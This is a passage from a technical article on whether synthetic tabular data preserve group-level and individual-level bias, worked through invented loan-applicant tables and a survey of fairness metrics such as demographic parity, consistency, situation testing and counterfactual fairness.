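# Group-level and individual-level bias in synthetic data: which is preserved, and why

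## Synthetic data and how bias is measured in it

Synthetic data are artificial records drawn from a statistical model fitted to real ones. For example, a synthetic version of a hospital's patient table has the same columns and plausible rows, but no row belongs to a real patient. Researchers and companies use such tables for work that the originals are too private to allow, including checking for discrimination. A common view is that a synthetic table keeps the aggregate bias of its original, such as a gap in approval rates between men and women, but loses bias at the level of individuals, such as a lender treating two similar people differently. Testing that view requires defining exactly what counts as bias in a table and how close a synthetic figure must come to the real one.

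### Where synthetic tables come from

*Synthetic Tabular Data Generation* (Challagundla, Dorodchi and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual definition of synthetic data. A modeller estimates the unknown probability distribution that the real records follow, then samples new records from that estimate. The fitted model is called the generator, and any pattern it misses will be missing from the synthetic table, however many rows the modeller draws.

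With three or four columns, the estimate can be the share of real records that has each combination of values. This does not work for wider tables, because most combinations occur rarely or never in the real data. Platzer and Reutterer (2021), in *Holdout-Based Fidelity and Privacy Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data*, count 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples of columns in a table of 50 columns, and the number of full combinations grows exponentially. Every generator for a wide table therefore simplifies the estimate, and different types of generator leave out different information.

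Synthetic tables are usually released to protect privacy. *The Problem of Fairness in Synthetic Healthcare Data* (Bhanot, Qi and colleagues, 2021) explains that laws such as the US HIPAA and the EU GDPR restrict access to medical records. Statistical agencies and financial regulators have the same difficulty. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) has looked into releasing synthetic values instead of observed ones, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) held a "DataSprint" in August 2020 to develop synthetic data with firms. In the older statistical tradition, synthetic tables were used to prepare an analysis. *General and specific utility measures for synthetic data* (Snoke, Raab and colleagues, 2016) reports that researchers explored the synthetic files of the US Census Bureau and the Scottish Longitudinal Study, but almost always took their published results from the original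 records.

Vendors now offer synthetic tables as full replacements for real data. Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?*, object that in general neither the controller who holds the real records nor the user who receives the synthetic ones knows which properties of the real data the synthetic data preserves. A synthetic table that protects privacy cannot preserve them all, because an attacker with accurate enough answers to enough simple questions about a dataset can reconstruct most of its records, as a line of work that began with Dinur and Nissim in 2003 shows. The amount of bias could be one of the properties that the table gets wrong.

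Synthetic data may be the only data an auditor can get. According to *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025), outside auditors of automated decisions get data mostly on the terms of the organisation they are auditing. The Dutch government, for example, refused a technical audit of SyRI, its system for detecting welfare fraud. Synthetic data looks like a compromise because it has individual rows that don't correspond to real people. Both the consultancy Deloitte and the NGO Algorithm Audit include it in their auditing frameworks.

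Yuan and Wang (2025), in *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, propose that the auditor generate a synthetic table as soon as the real one arrives, discard the original so that nobody can steal it, and test every later model on the copy. They add noise to make the copies differentially private, which guarantees that any one person's record barely affects the release. After discarding the original, the auditor can no longer check the copy against it.

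### A loan table and four group metrics

The table below describes 100 invented loan applicants. Its totals match a worked example in *Fairness Metrics* (Garg, Villasenor and Foggo, 2020). X is the applicant's income band. S is the applicant's sex, which is the protected attribute here. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or race, on which unequal treatment is suspect. Y is the lender's decision, 1 for approval and 0 for refusal.

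| Income band (X) | Sex (S) | Applicants | Approved (Y = 1) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Men | 30 | 24 | 0.8 |
| High | Women | 10 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Low | Men | 30 | 12 | 0.4 |
| Low | Women | 30 | 6 | 0.2 |
| Both | Men | 60 | 36 | 0.6 |
| Both | Women | 40 | 12 | 0.3 |

Half of the men but only a quarter of the women are in the high-income band, so some of the difference in approval rates is associated with income. Income band doesn't account for the rest, because the men's approval rate is 0.2 higher than the women's within each band.

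Group metrics compare averages between protected groups. The simplest is the **demographic parity gap**, the difference between the two approval rates (the upright bar means "given"):

P(Y = 1 | S = man) − P(Y = 1 | S = woman) = 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3

Yuan and Wang report the size of the gap without its sign. The sign is worth keeping because a synthetic table could turn a gap in favour of men into one in favour of women.

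The **disparate impact ratio** divides one rate by the other:

P(Y = 1 | S = woman) / P(Y = 1 | S = man) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

A fair lender would have a gap near 0 and a ratio near 1, as *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) explains for a bank. In the United States, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's "80 percent rule" sets the threshold for the ratio at 0.8, and this lender's ratio of 0.5 is well below it. When approvals are rare, the gap can be small even if the ratio is far from 1. With approval rates of 0.06 and 0.03, for example, the ratio would still be 0.5, but the gap would be only 0.03.

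Neither figure takes account of whether the applicants would have repaid. For that the table needs another column, R, which is 1 for an applicant who would repay the loan and 0 for one who would default. Garg and colleagues supply the counts:

| | Men approved | Men refused | Women approved | Women refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay (R = 1) | 28 | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| Would default (R = 0) | 8 | 12 | 4 | 16 |

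A real lender never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid, so a released loan table will rarely have this column in full. The column also shows why a parity gap does not prove discrimination. A lender who knew exactly who would repay would approve 40 of the 60 men and 20 of the 40 women, which is still a gap of about 0.17.

The **equalized odds gap** compares how the lender treats men and women who would behave in the same way. It has two parts, one for people who would repay and one for people who would default:

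P(Y = 1 | R = 1, S = man) − P(Y = 1 | R = 1, S = woman) = 28/40 − 8/20 = 0.3

P(Y = 1 | R = 0, S = man) − P(Y = 1 | R = 0, S = woman) = 8/20 − 4/20 = 0.2

Garg and colleagues' text swaps the two default-side rates, so the rates given here are calculated from their counts. If a single number is needed, one option is the larger of the two parts, 0.3. Another is their average, which Zaccour and colleagues use in one of their case studies and which would give 0.25 here.

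The **predictive parity gap** turns the question round and asks how often an approval proves to be a good one:

P(R = 1 | Y = 1, S = man) − P(R = 1 | Y = 1, S = woman) = 28/36 − 8/12 = 0.11

These metrics can disagree about the same decisions, and sometimes they must. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived an identity that links them within each group. Write p for the share of the group that would repay, and PPV for the share of approvals that are good. Then

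P(Y = 1 | R = 0) = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × P(Y = 1 | R = 1)

For the men this gives 2 × 8/28 × 0.7 = 0.4, as it should. If p differs between two groups and PPV does not, the two parts of the equalized odds gap cannot both be zero. Chouldechova was explaining a dispute over COMPAS, a tool American courts use to predict reoffending. Its critics had found that error rates differed between black and white defendants, while its makers had found that predictive value was equal. Both were right, because 51% of the black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39% of the white defendants.

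The identity also applies to synthetic data, so if a generator changes one group's repayment rate, at least one of the other three quantities for that group must also change. A finding that "the bias" survived synthesis is therefore incomplete without the metric used to measure it.

Individual fairness requires a lender to treat applicants similarly if they are similar in the ways that matter for the loan. *The AR Fairness Metamodel* (2026) presents it alongside the group criteria. If a man and a woman in the high band have the same debts and repayment history, and the lender approves only the man, the lender has violated individual fairness even if men and women have equal approval rates overall. Several formal measures try to quantify such violations.

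### Three objects of measurement

All of these metrics need a column of decisions, and studies of synthetic data take that column from different places.

Bias can be measured in the recorded decisions themselves. The analyst computes the gap in column Y for both the real and synthetic tables, then compares the two. This is the most literal sense in which a dataset can be biased, and measuring it requires no predictive model.

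It can instead come from a **model trained on synthetic data** and tested on real people. *Generating High-quality Privacy-preserving Synthetic Data* (2026) describes the usual protocol, which compares a model trained on synthetic records with one trained on real records, testing both on real data. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) applies fairness corrections to classifiers trained on synthetic data. Such a model need not repeat the bias of its training data, even when those data are perfect. Suppose a model learns from the loan table to give each applicant the most common decision for people of the same income and sex. It will approve everyone in the high band and refuse everyone in the low one. Its demographic parity gap is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, compared with 0.3 in the records, and the difference of 0.2 within each band disappears. The same would happen with the real table, so synthesis does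 not cause the loss. Only the comparison with a model trained on real data can reveal this, and Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) note in *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* that some evaluations do not consider whether the real data would have given a fair model.

The decisions can also come from an **existing model tested on synthetic records**. This is the auditor's situation, where the bank already has its model and the synthetic table only supplies applicants to try it on. Yuan and Wang point out that the real table used to fit the generator contains S and Y but not the output of the bank's model, so the generator cannot copy that output's relation to S directly. Suppose the bank's rule is to approve the high income band and refuse the low one, which gives a gap of 0.25 on the real applicants. Now take a synthetic table that reproduces the counts of S with Y exactly but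 assigns income without regard to sex. Its recorded decisions still have a gap of 0.3. But 40% of its men and 40% of its women are in the high band, so the bank's rule has no gap on these records, and an auditor would clear it.

Inconsistent terms add to the confusion. Andrey and colleagues use "disparate impact" differently, to mean that a generator produces less accurate synthetic records for some groups, such as women, than for others. Bhanot and colleagues similarly call synthetic health data "fair" when the data represent every subgroup about equally well. A generator that copied the loan table perfectly would meet both standards, but its output would still have the full gap of 0.3.

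### When a metric counts as preserved

A metric's value on synthetic data will almost never equal its value on the real data, because even two samples from the same source differ. The metric therefore counts as preserved if these two values differ by no more than its values on two random samples of the real data would.

Platzer and Reutterer built their test of general accuracy on this idea. They split the real records at random into two halves and gave the generator only one. They then measured the distance from that half to the synthetic table, averaged over many small tables of counts, and compared it with the distance between the two real halves. Snoke and colleagues calculate a similar standard. They train a classifier to tell real rows from synthetic ones and divide its success by the success expected if the synthesis model were correct. For fairness metrics, Zaccour and colleagues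 resample the real audit data to get a 95% interval for each metric and count how many synthetic values fall inside it.

The standard is stricter for larger datasets. If two random samples of 100 applicants were drawn from a population with the loan table's approval rates, their parity gaps would be within about 0.27 of each other 95% of the time. Synthetic gaps of 0.2 and 0.05 would both pass easily. With 10,000 applicants, the allowed difference is only about 0.027, and a synthetic gap of 0.2 would clearly fail.

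The test is uninformative when the real sample is too small to distinguish the gap from zero. In their study of recidivism predictions, Zaccour and colleagues found that when the true gap was −0.07, more than 10% of real samples of 1,000 people showed a gap with the wrong sign, as did 25% of samples of 500. With that much noise, a synthetic table with no gap would count as preserving the real one.

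A fixed tolerance is worse. Yuan and Wang averaged the differences between real and synthetic values over several fairness measures, found the average below 0.1 for every dataset and model, and concluded that synthetic data were a good approximation. They tested an existing model for sex bias on one dataset of about 100,000 hospital patients. The demographic parity gap was 0.0135 on the real records and 0.0015 on the synthetic ones. The difference is only 0.012, but none of the real values for this dataset was above 0.022, so a synthetic table that made the model look perfectly fair on every measure would also have had an average difference far below 0.1.

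The comparison with random samples is stricter. If the patients divide about equally by sex, two samples of that size would differ by less than 0.009 95% of the time, even at the rates where chance variation is greatest, and 0.012 is outside that range. The loss is even clearer as a share of the original gap, eight ninths of which had gone.

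## Measures of individual-level unfairness

Group metrics compare averages, so they cannot show whether a lender treated one applicant worse than a similar one. Of the measures that can, some need only a table of decisions, while others need access to the lender's model or a theory of what causes what. They also differ in whether they detect discrimination, where similar people get different decisions because of a protected attribute such as sex or race, or erratic treatment, where the decisions differ for unrelated reasons.

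Eight invented applicants and two invented lenders are enough to show how the measures behave:

| Applicant | Sex | Income ($1,000s) | Weekly hours | One-sided lender | Erratic lender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Man | 30 | 40 | Approves | Refuses |
| B | Woman | 31 | 20 | Refuses | Approves |
| C | Man | 32 | 40 | Approves | Approves |
| D | Woman | 33 | 20 | Refuses | Refuses |
| E | Man | 40 | 40 | Approves | Refuses |
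| F | Woman | 41 | 20 | Refuses | Approves |
| G | Man | 42 | 40 | Approves | Approves |
| H | Woman | 43 | 20 | Refuses | Refuses |

The one-sided lender approves every man and refuses every woman, so its demographic parity gap is 1. Because all the men work full time and all the women work part time, nobody can tell from the table whether this lender decides by sex or by hours. The erratic lender approves two men and two women, so its gap is 0, and neither income nor hours explains its choices.

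### The Lipschitz condition

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues gave individual fairness its standard definition in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011). They assume a similarity metric, d(x, y), which gives the distance between two applicants for the purposes of the loan. They also treat a decision as a matter of probability, with M(x) standing for applicant x's chances of approval and refusal. A lender is fair if, for every pair of applicants,

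D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where D is a distance between the two sets of chances. For a yes-or-no decision, D can simply be the difference between the two approval probabilities. Two applicants at a distance of 0.05 may then have approval chances of 0.70 and 0.74, but not 0.70 and 0.80. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition: the output may not change faster than the input.

Suppose d is the difference in income divided by $20,000, so A and B are 0.05 apart. If the one-sided lender was certain to approve A and to refuse B, D is 1, which is 20 times what the condition allows. All 16 pairs of a man and a woman violate the condition. The erratic lender also has 16 violating pairs, because it too approved four people and refused four, and no two applicants are far enough apart to justify opposite decisions. The condition does not include the protected attribute, so a violation is evidence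 that similar people were treated differently, whatever the reason.

The qualifier "if the lender was certain" is needed because a table records only one decision per person, and B might have been denied despite a 40% chance of approval. To test the condition properly, an auditor needs a model they can query for probabilities. Even then, nobody can check every possible pair of applicants. Kim, Reingold and Rothblum point out in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) that no method based on sampling can guarantee the condition for the whole population.

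Researchers therefore use summaries. In *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness*, Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2026) divide each pair's difference in output by the distance between them, and take the 99th percentile of these ratios instead of the maximum. This makes the measure more stable, but a table of 10,000 people has about 50 million pairs, so the result doesn't depend on how far the largest 500,000 ratios exceed it.

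Yurochkin and Sun (2020), in *SenSeI*, average over people instead. Their measure matches each applicant with an altered version, chosen to change the model's output as much as possible while the average distance moved stays below a limit ε. The model passes if the average change in output is at most δ. They prove that if a model passes, the share of people who have a counterpart within ε whose output differs by τ or more is at most δ/τ. With δ = 0.01 and τ = 0.5, that is at most 2% of people, all of whom could be women.

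Passing the condition is weak evidence of fairness. Dwork and colleagues note that a classifier that gives everyone the same chance of each outcome always satisfies it. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, describes an admissions system that recommends rejecting every applicant to a college. This system treats similar people similarly, but applicants who could have succeeded there still have a legitimate complaint.

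### Consistency

Consistency, which Zemel and colleagues introduced in 2013, needs no model. AIF360, an open-source toolkit of fairness metrics, calculates it from a table of features and a column of outcomes:

consistency = 1 − (1/n) Σᵢ | yᵢ − (1/k) Σⱼ yⱼ |

Here n is the number of people, yᵢ is person i's outcome, and the inner sum runs over that person's k nearest neighbours. The toolkit's default is k = 5. A score of 1 means that everyone got the same outcome as all their neighbours. (An older page of the AIF360 documentation puts the 1/k in the wrong place. Its version would give only 0.2 to a lender that approves everybody.)

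With k = 3 and distance measured by income alone, the neighbours of A are B, C and D. The one-sided lender approved A but only one of those three, so A's term is |1 − 1/3| = 2/3. The other seven terms are also 2/3, so the lender's consistency is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. The erratic lender has the same score because it also approved two people and refused two in each income cluster, and consistency does not depend on which two were women.

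According to Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu (2023), in *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems*, Zemel and colleagues used Manhattan distance, which is the sum of the differences in each column. With hours included in this distance, B is 1 + 20 = 21 away from A, the nearest man, but only 12 away from H, the farthest woman. Every woman's three neighbours are now women, and every man's are men. The one-sided lender's consistency rises to a perfect 1, although it refused every woman, while the erratic lender's stays at 1/3. Leaving the sex column among the features can have the same effect.

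A lender that discriminates by sex can score well on consistency even when no column in the data separates the sexes. Suppose that 5% of applicants are women, scattered evenly among the men, and that the lender approves all the men and none of the women. A woman's term in the sum is about 0.95 and a man's about 0.05, so the average is 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, and consistency is about 0.9. A lender that refused a random 5% of applicants would also score about 0.9. Consistency therefore does not rule out discrimination when it is high or establish it when it is low.

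### Where the similarity metric comes from

Adding hours worked raised the one-sided lender's consistency score from 1/3 to 1 without changing any of its decisions. Which score is right depends on whether part-time workers are worse credit risks than full-time workers with the same income, and no consistency formula can determine that.

Even the choice of units affects the score. If the table gave income in dollars instead of thousands, A would be 1,020 from B and 2,000 from C, hours would barely affect the distances, and the score would fall back to 1/3. Analysts usually avoid this by rescaling the columns to a common spread. This gives every column about the same weight, which is also a judgement about relevance, though it looks like a technical step.

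Dwork and colleagues left it to others to supply the similarity metric. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) endorses this approach and mentions an alternative from Ilvento, in which a human arbiter helps to decide who is similar. *fAux* (Castiglione, Wu and colleagues, 2022) lists the metrics that researchers use in practice. Some use unweighted distances. Others learn a metric from pairs of people that experts have labelled, or take weights from a simple model trained to predict the protected attribute from the other columns.

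Those weights are meant to discount differences that correlate with the protected attribute. For text, Yurochkin and Sun describe metrics of this kind that ignore variation in certain sensitive directions. In the eight-applicant table, hours predict sex perfectly, so such a metric would disregard them. Each woman's neighbours would then include men again, and the one-sided lender would fail the test. The choice of metric can turn a measure of erratic treatment into something closer to a test for discrimination, because people who differ mainly in ways linked to sex now count as similar. But if hours do predict repayment, the metric has also discarded a legitimate reason for different decisions.

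*Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026) proposes learning the metric by asking people which of two individuals is more similar to a third. People find such comparisons easier than putting a number on a distance. The algorithm turns the answers into a Mahalanobis distance, which weights the columns differently and allows for correlations between them. But Fleisher warns that metrics learned from human judgements risk encoding the judges' implicit bias. For example, if loan officers think of part-time workers as a different sort of applicant, their answers would produce a metric that places B far from A.

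Extra columns are also a problem because, with enough of them, everyone is far from everyone else and the Lipschitz condition permits almost any pattern of decisions.

### Cases that the average hides

In 2025, Waller and colleagues criticised consistency because the score is sensitive to the metric and its averaging can obscure unfairness to individuals, as Pérez-Peralta and colleagues summarise. Waller and colleagues instead keep a score for each person, which for yes-or-no decisions is the share of the person's k neighbours who got the same decision. They report the proportion of people whose score reaches a threshold, along with a version of the average in which anyone below the threshold counts as zero.

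*Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (Zhao and Ng, 2026) calculated all of these for a model trained on Adult, a standard set of US census records used to predict who earns more than $50,000. With five neighbours, the average consistency was 0.89, but 8.6% of people scored below 0.5, meaning that at least three of their five neighbours got the opposite prediction. The gap between the two averages implies that the mean score for this 8.6% was about 0.25. On COMPAS, the reoffending data, the average was 0.88 and 9.6% of people scored below 0.5.

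These per-person scores show that someone was treated unusually, but not whether sex or race had anything to do with it. In the example with 5% women, about 5% of people would have low scores whether the lender was refusing women or refusing people at random. To distinguish the two, an auditor has to check who the low scorers are. *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?* (Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues, 2025) adapts individual scores to measure how harm is distributed between subgroups while keeping the evidence about each person.

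Zhao and Ng propose a finer score. It compares a person's predicted probability, rather than the final yes or no, with a weighted average of the probabilities for everyone within a set distance, giving closer people more weight. Two applicants with approval probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 are therefore treated as nearly the same, even if one is approved and the other rejected. Zhao and Ng acknowledge that the score has weaknesses. A person at 0.5 with one neighbour at 0 and another at 1 appears perfectly consistent because the differences cancel. A person with no neighbours in range automatically gets a perfect score. Anyone's score can also change when different people join the comparison group.

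Which people appear badly treated depends on which of the two scores is used. The correlation between the scores' rankings of people was 0.26 to 0.29 for the Adult model, depending on how the neighbours' probabilities were averaged, and about zero for COMPAS. One person in the Adult data had a predicted probability of 0.04 and five neighbours who all got the opposite prediction. This person had the worst possible score on Waller and colleagues' measure but was among the most consistent people on Zhao and Ng's. They explain such cases by pointing to predictions that are close together on either side of the cut-off. That can hardly apply at 0.04 if the cut-off is the usual 0.5. A likelier explanation is that this person had almost nobody within range.

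Zhao and Ng also trained models to be more consistent. On COMPAS, the strongest setting raised the average of Waller and colleagues' score from 0.88 to 0.99, but the model's AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.62. AUC measures how well a model ranks people by risk, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is a milder version of Fleisher's example of a college that rejects everyone, because a model can treat neighbours alike by distinguishing less between people in general.

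Neighbour-based scores are also unstable, because small changes in the features can change who the neighbours are. *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits* (Maity, 2026) gives a condition that rules this out. A person's margin is the distance to the nearest non-neighbour minus the distance to the farthest neighbour. If every record moves by less than a quarter of that margin, the person keeps the same neighbours. Applicant D's farthest neighbour by income is A, $3,000 away, and the nearest non-neighbour is E, $7,000 away. The margin is therefore $4,000, and D keeps the same neighbours if every income shifts by less than $1,000. Real tables lack such clear clusters, and the margins can be tiny. The number of records also matters, since neighbours are farther away in a small table.

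Maity calls the expected change in a score under random shifts its "audit volatility", and measured it on Adult, COMPAS and a set of bank marketing records while keeping the model's predictions fixed. People's neighbours changed most on COMPAS. Combining the comparisons with a person's ten neighbours by taking the median, or an average without the extremes, gave steadier scores than taking the worst comparison. This is a problem for anyone who shares Waller and colleagues' concern, because the summaries that pick out extreme treatment are also the most sensitive to noise.

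### Situation testing and the conditional gap

Situation testing began as a field experiment, in which matched testers of different sex or race apply for the same job or flat. In 2011 Luong, Ruggieri and Turini adapted it to tables of past decisions. For each woman the lender refused, the analyst finds her k nearest neighbours among the other women and her k nearest neighbours among the men, then calculates

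difference = (share refused among the k women) − (share refused among the k men)

If the difference is above a chosen threshold, the analyst counts her as a likely victim of discrimination.

With k = 3 and distance by income, the one-sided lender refused all three of B's nearest women and none of her three nearest men, a difference of 1. The other three women get the same result. The erratic lender refused only D and H among the women. The difference is 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3 for D and 1/3 − 1/3 = 0 for H, so neither looks like a victim of discrimination. Situation testing distinguishes the two lenders where consistency did not, using the same table and the same distance, because it separates the neighbours by S.

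The method still relies on the metric. It always finds three men, however different they are from the woman. If the metric includes hours, every man in the table is at least 21 away from every woman, so the difference of 1 no longer compares similar people. An analyst should check these distances before drawing any conclusion. Factors missing from the table, such as repayment history, could also explain a difference.

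The strictest comparison uses only people who are alike in every other recorded attribute. The conditional gap is the difference in approval rates between men and women who share the same values x:

P(Y = 1 | X = x, S = man) − P(Y = 1 | X = x, S = woman)

In the table of 100 applicants, where X was the income band, the conditional gap was 0.2 in both bands. The conditional gap requires no metric, since "alike" means identical, but it often cannot be calculated. None of the eight applicants has an exact match of the opposite sex, and this problem becomes common in real tables as the number of columns grows.

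The conditional gap still compares averages, although the groups are very narrow. It detects systematic differences by sex but misses erratic treatment, which tends to cancel out when a group has enough people. For example, the lender approved 24 of the 30 high-income men in the larger table, but the conditional gap does not show whether the other 6 should have been refused.

### Flip tests and counterfactual fairness

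A flip test changes only the protected attribute in each applicant's record and runs the lender's model again. The result is the share of applicants whose decision changes.

The one-sided lender could be following the rule "approve men", in which case flipping the sex changes all eight decisions, or "approve anyone who works at least 35 hours", in which case it changes none. Both rules produce the same table, so a flip test requires a model to query. A flipped decision is direct evidence that the model's output depends on S itself. Castiglione and colleagues object that a model whose decisions don't flip may still be using a stand-in for S, as the second rule does with hours. Any model that doesn't take sex as an input passes automatically.

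Flipping a person's sex can also create people unlike anyone in the data. Applicant A becomes a woman who works 40 hours, but the table has no such woman, so a model trained on it would have had no examples of one to learn from.

Yurochkin and Sun interpret Bertrand and Mullainathan's hiring study as a flip test in which employers take the place of the model. Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés, to which they randomly assigned white-sounding or African-American-sounding names. The white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks. Yurochkin and Sun describe the outcome as the share of résumés whose result changes with the name, but the experiment can measure only the difference between the average callback rates. If 10% of employers would call back only an applicant with a white-sounding name and 4% only one with an African-American-sounding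 name, the rates differ by 6 points, which is the net advantage of white-sounding names, but 14% of the individual decisions depend on the name.

Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues defined in 2017, deals with stand-ins by changing S together with everything that S influences. The lender must give a person the same chances of approval as in a world where that person had been of the other sex. In symbols, for a woman with attributes x,

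P(Ŷ(S←woman) = 1 | X = x, S = woman) = P(Ŷ(S←man) = 1 | X = x, S = woman)

where Ŷ(S←man) is the decision she would have got if her sex had been set to "man" and its effects had followed.

Working out those effects takes a causal model. Suppose that being a woman reduces a person's working week by 20 hours, for instance because women do more of the childcare, so that

hours = 40 − 20 × (1 if a woman, 0 if a man) + u

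where u covers everything else about the person. Applicant B works 20 hours, so her u is 0. Keep u at 0, set the sex to "man", and the hours become 40. The 35-hour rule would then approve B, which means it is not counterfactually fair, even though it passes the flip test.

Suppose instead that sex has no effect on hours, and this lender happens to attract full-time men and part-time women. B would still work 20 hours as a man and would still be refused, so the same rule is fair. Both causal models fit all eight records. Whether the rule is fair therefore depends on an assumption that the table cannot confirm, and Castiglione and colleagues observe that causal models are rarely available.

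Some methods try to do without one. FlipTest (Black and colleagues, 2019) approximates counterfactual fairness. It uses a generative neural network to match each person with a realistic counterpart from the other group, so it is not a simple flip test, despite its name. Castiglione and colleagues' method trains a second model to predict the protected attribute from the other columns. It flags a person if the small changes that would alter this prediction would also alter the lender's output. Castiglione and colleagues also found that tests based on a similarity metric could have low precision, meaning that many of the flagged cases were not discrimination. This fits the eight-applicant table, where similarity alone could not distinguish the one-sided lender from the erratic one.

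### Generalized entropy

Speicher and colleagues took a different approach in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* (2018), borrowing indices that economists use for income inequality. Each person i receives a benefit bᵢ from the decision, and μ is the average benefit. For any α other than 0 or 1, the generalized entropy index is

E = 1 / (n α (α − 1)) × Σᵢ [ (bᵢ/μ)^α − 1 ]

The index is 0 if everyone benefits equally. (Pérez-Peralta and colleagues print α(1 − α) in the denominator, which would make the index negative at α = 2.) It is exactly the sum of a between-group part and a within-group part. The between-group part is the value of the index when each person's benefit is replaced with their group's average. The within-group part is a weighted sum of the inequality inside each group.

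Let the benefit be 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and let α be 2. Both lenders approve half of the applicants, and both have a total of

1/16 × [4 × (4 − 1) + 4 × (0 − 1)] = 0.5

For the one-sided lender, all of this is between groups, because everyone has their group's average benefit, and for the erratic lender, all of it is within groups. The split therefore distinguishes the two lenders without a similarity metric.

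The within-group part is still a poor measure of whether similar people get similar treatment, because the index ignores whether the people with unequal benefits were alike. A third lender that approved the four applicants earning $40,000 or more would also have 0 between groups and 0.5 within them, the same as the erratic lender, although its decisions follow income exactly. Speicher and colleagues partly avoid this problem by defining benefit relative to what a person deserved: 1 for a correct decision, 2 for an undeserved approval and 0 for an undeserved refusal. If the four approved applicants were the ones who would repay, the third lender's index would be 0. This version requires the repayment column, which a real lender never has in full.

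When benefits are 0 or 1 and α = 2, total inequality is ½(1/μ − 1), which depends only on the overall approval rate μ. In the table of 100 applicants, the total is 0.54 and the between-group part is 0.05. More than 90% of the inequality is therefore within groups, even though women's approval rate is half of men's. At a fixed approval rate, reducing one part increases the other by the same amount. The value in a sample also differs from the value in the population, and *Impacts of Individual Fairness on Group Fairness* (2022) analyses the size of this error.

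Speicher and colleagues see such trade-offs as a conflict between individual and group fairness, but philosophers disagree about how deep the conflict is. Fleisher argues that individual fairness cannot serve as a definition of fairness, and that its methods should neither take priority over others nor be used alone. Binns argued in 2020 that the two kinds of fairness don't conflict in principle, since the same egalitarian concerns can motivate both, and that the apparent conflict comes from applying metrics without asking what makes a particular inequality unfair. On either view, an auditor should report both kinds of metric, and decide which differences between applicants are legitimate reasons for different treatment before choosing a distance or a benefit.

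### Statistical tests

Any of these scores could be bad by chance, so an auditor also needs to know how much of a result is sampling error. In 2020, Xue, Yurochkin and Sun published a test for individual bias. They used an optimisation problem to find the largest differences in treatment between similar people, then worked out how its solution varies from sample to sample. This gives a confidence interval and a test with a known rate of false alarms. They applied the method to COMPAS.

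In 2021, Subha Maity and colleagues introduced a test that alters each record step by step to make the model perform worse, while keeping the altered person similar to the original. The auditor then tests whether performance drops on average by more than a set tolerance. Castiglione and colleagues caution that such searches can be unstable and can produce combinations of attributes that no real applicant has.

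Both tests require a model to query and a similarity metric, and the meaning of a significant result depends on the metric. Such a result shows that the model is sensitive to small differences of any kind if the metric is a plain distance, but it is evidence of discrimination if the metric discounts whatever predicts sex. Larger samples reduce the sampling error but do not correct a badly chosen metric. Yurochkin and Sun prove that the error for their averaged version of the Lipschitz condition shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many records.

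### What each measure needs

All of the measures start from a set of applicants' records. The table lists what else each one requires.

| Measure | Also needs | What a bad score is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz condition | A model to query for probabilities; a similarity metric | Different treatment of similar people, for any reason |
| Consistency, averaged or per person | Decisions; a similarity metric | Different treatment of similar people, for any reason |
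| Situation testing | Decisions and S; a similarity metric | Worse treatment of one group among similar people |
| Conditional gap | Decisions and S; people of both groups with identical attributes | Worse treatment of one group among people alike on record |
| Flip test | S; a model to query | Direct use of S by the model |
| Counterfactual fairness | S; a model to query; a causal model | Influence of S, directly or through other attributes |
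| Generalized entropy, between groups | Benefits and S | Unequal average benefits, as with a group metric |
| Generalized entropy, within groups | Benefits and S | Unequal benefits inside a group, whether or not its members are similar |
| Tests by Xue and colleagues and by Subha Maity and colleagues | A model to query; a similarity metric | Different treatment of similar people beyond what chance explains |

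## What a synthetic dataset must reproduce for each measure to be preserved

The demographic parity gap in recorded decisions depends on only two columns of a table, group and decision. A conditional gap also depends on every column used to decide which people are alike. A generator can therefore reproduce the parity gap exactly but get the conditional gaps badly wrong.

*Synthetic Tabular Data* (2025) gives the standard vocabulary. A 2-way marginal is the distribution over two attributes, such as country and sex. A k-way marginal covers k attributes, and the joint distribution covers every attribute in the dataset. In practice, a marginal is a table of counts, one for each combination of values.

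The parity gap depends only on the 2-way marginal of S and Y. In the earlier table of 100 loan applicants, this marginal has four counts: 36 men approved, 24 men refused, 12 women approved and 28 women refused. Any synthetic table with these four counts has the same gap of 0.3, even if the values in income or any other column differ.

### How far the parity gap can move

Most synthetic tables will get the four counts slightly wrong. The usual measure of this error is total variation distance (TV). *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) defines it as half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. *On Consistent Bayesian Inference from Synthetic Data* (2023) uses an equivalent definition, the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any event. If the synthetic counts are 34, 26, 13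 and 27, the four shares are off by 0.02, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, so TV is 0.03.

The second definition leads to a bound on the error in the gap. For one group s, let p be its share of the real table and a the share of the real table that is both in the group and approved. Let p′ and a′ be the same shares in the synthetic table. The error in the group's approval rate is

a/p − a′/p′ = (a − a′)/p + (a′/p′) × (p′ − p)/p

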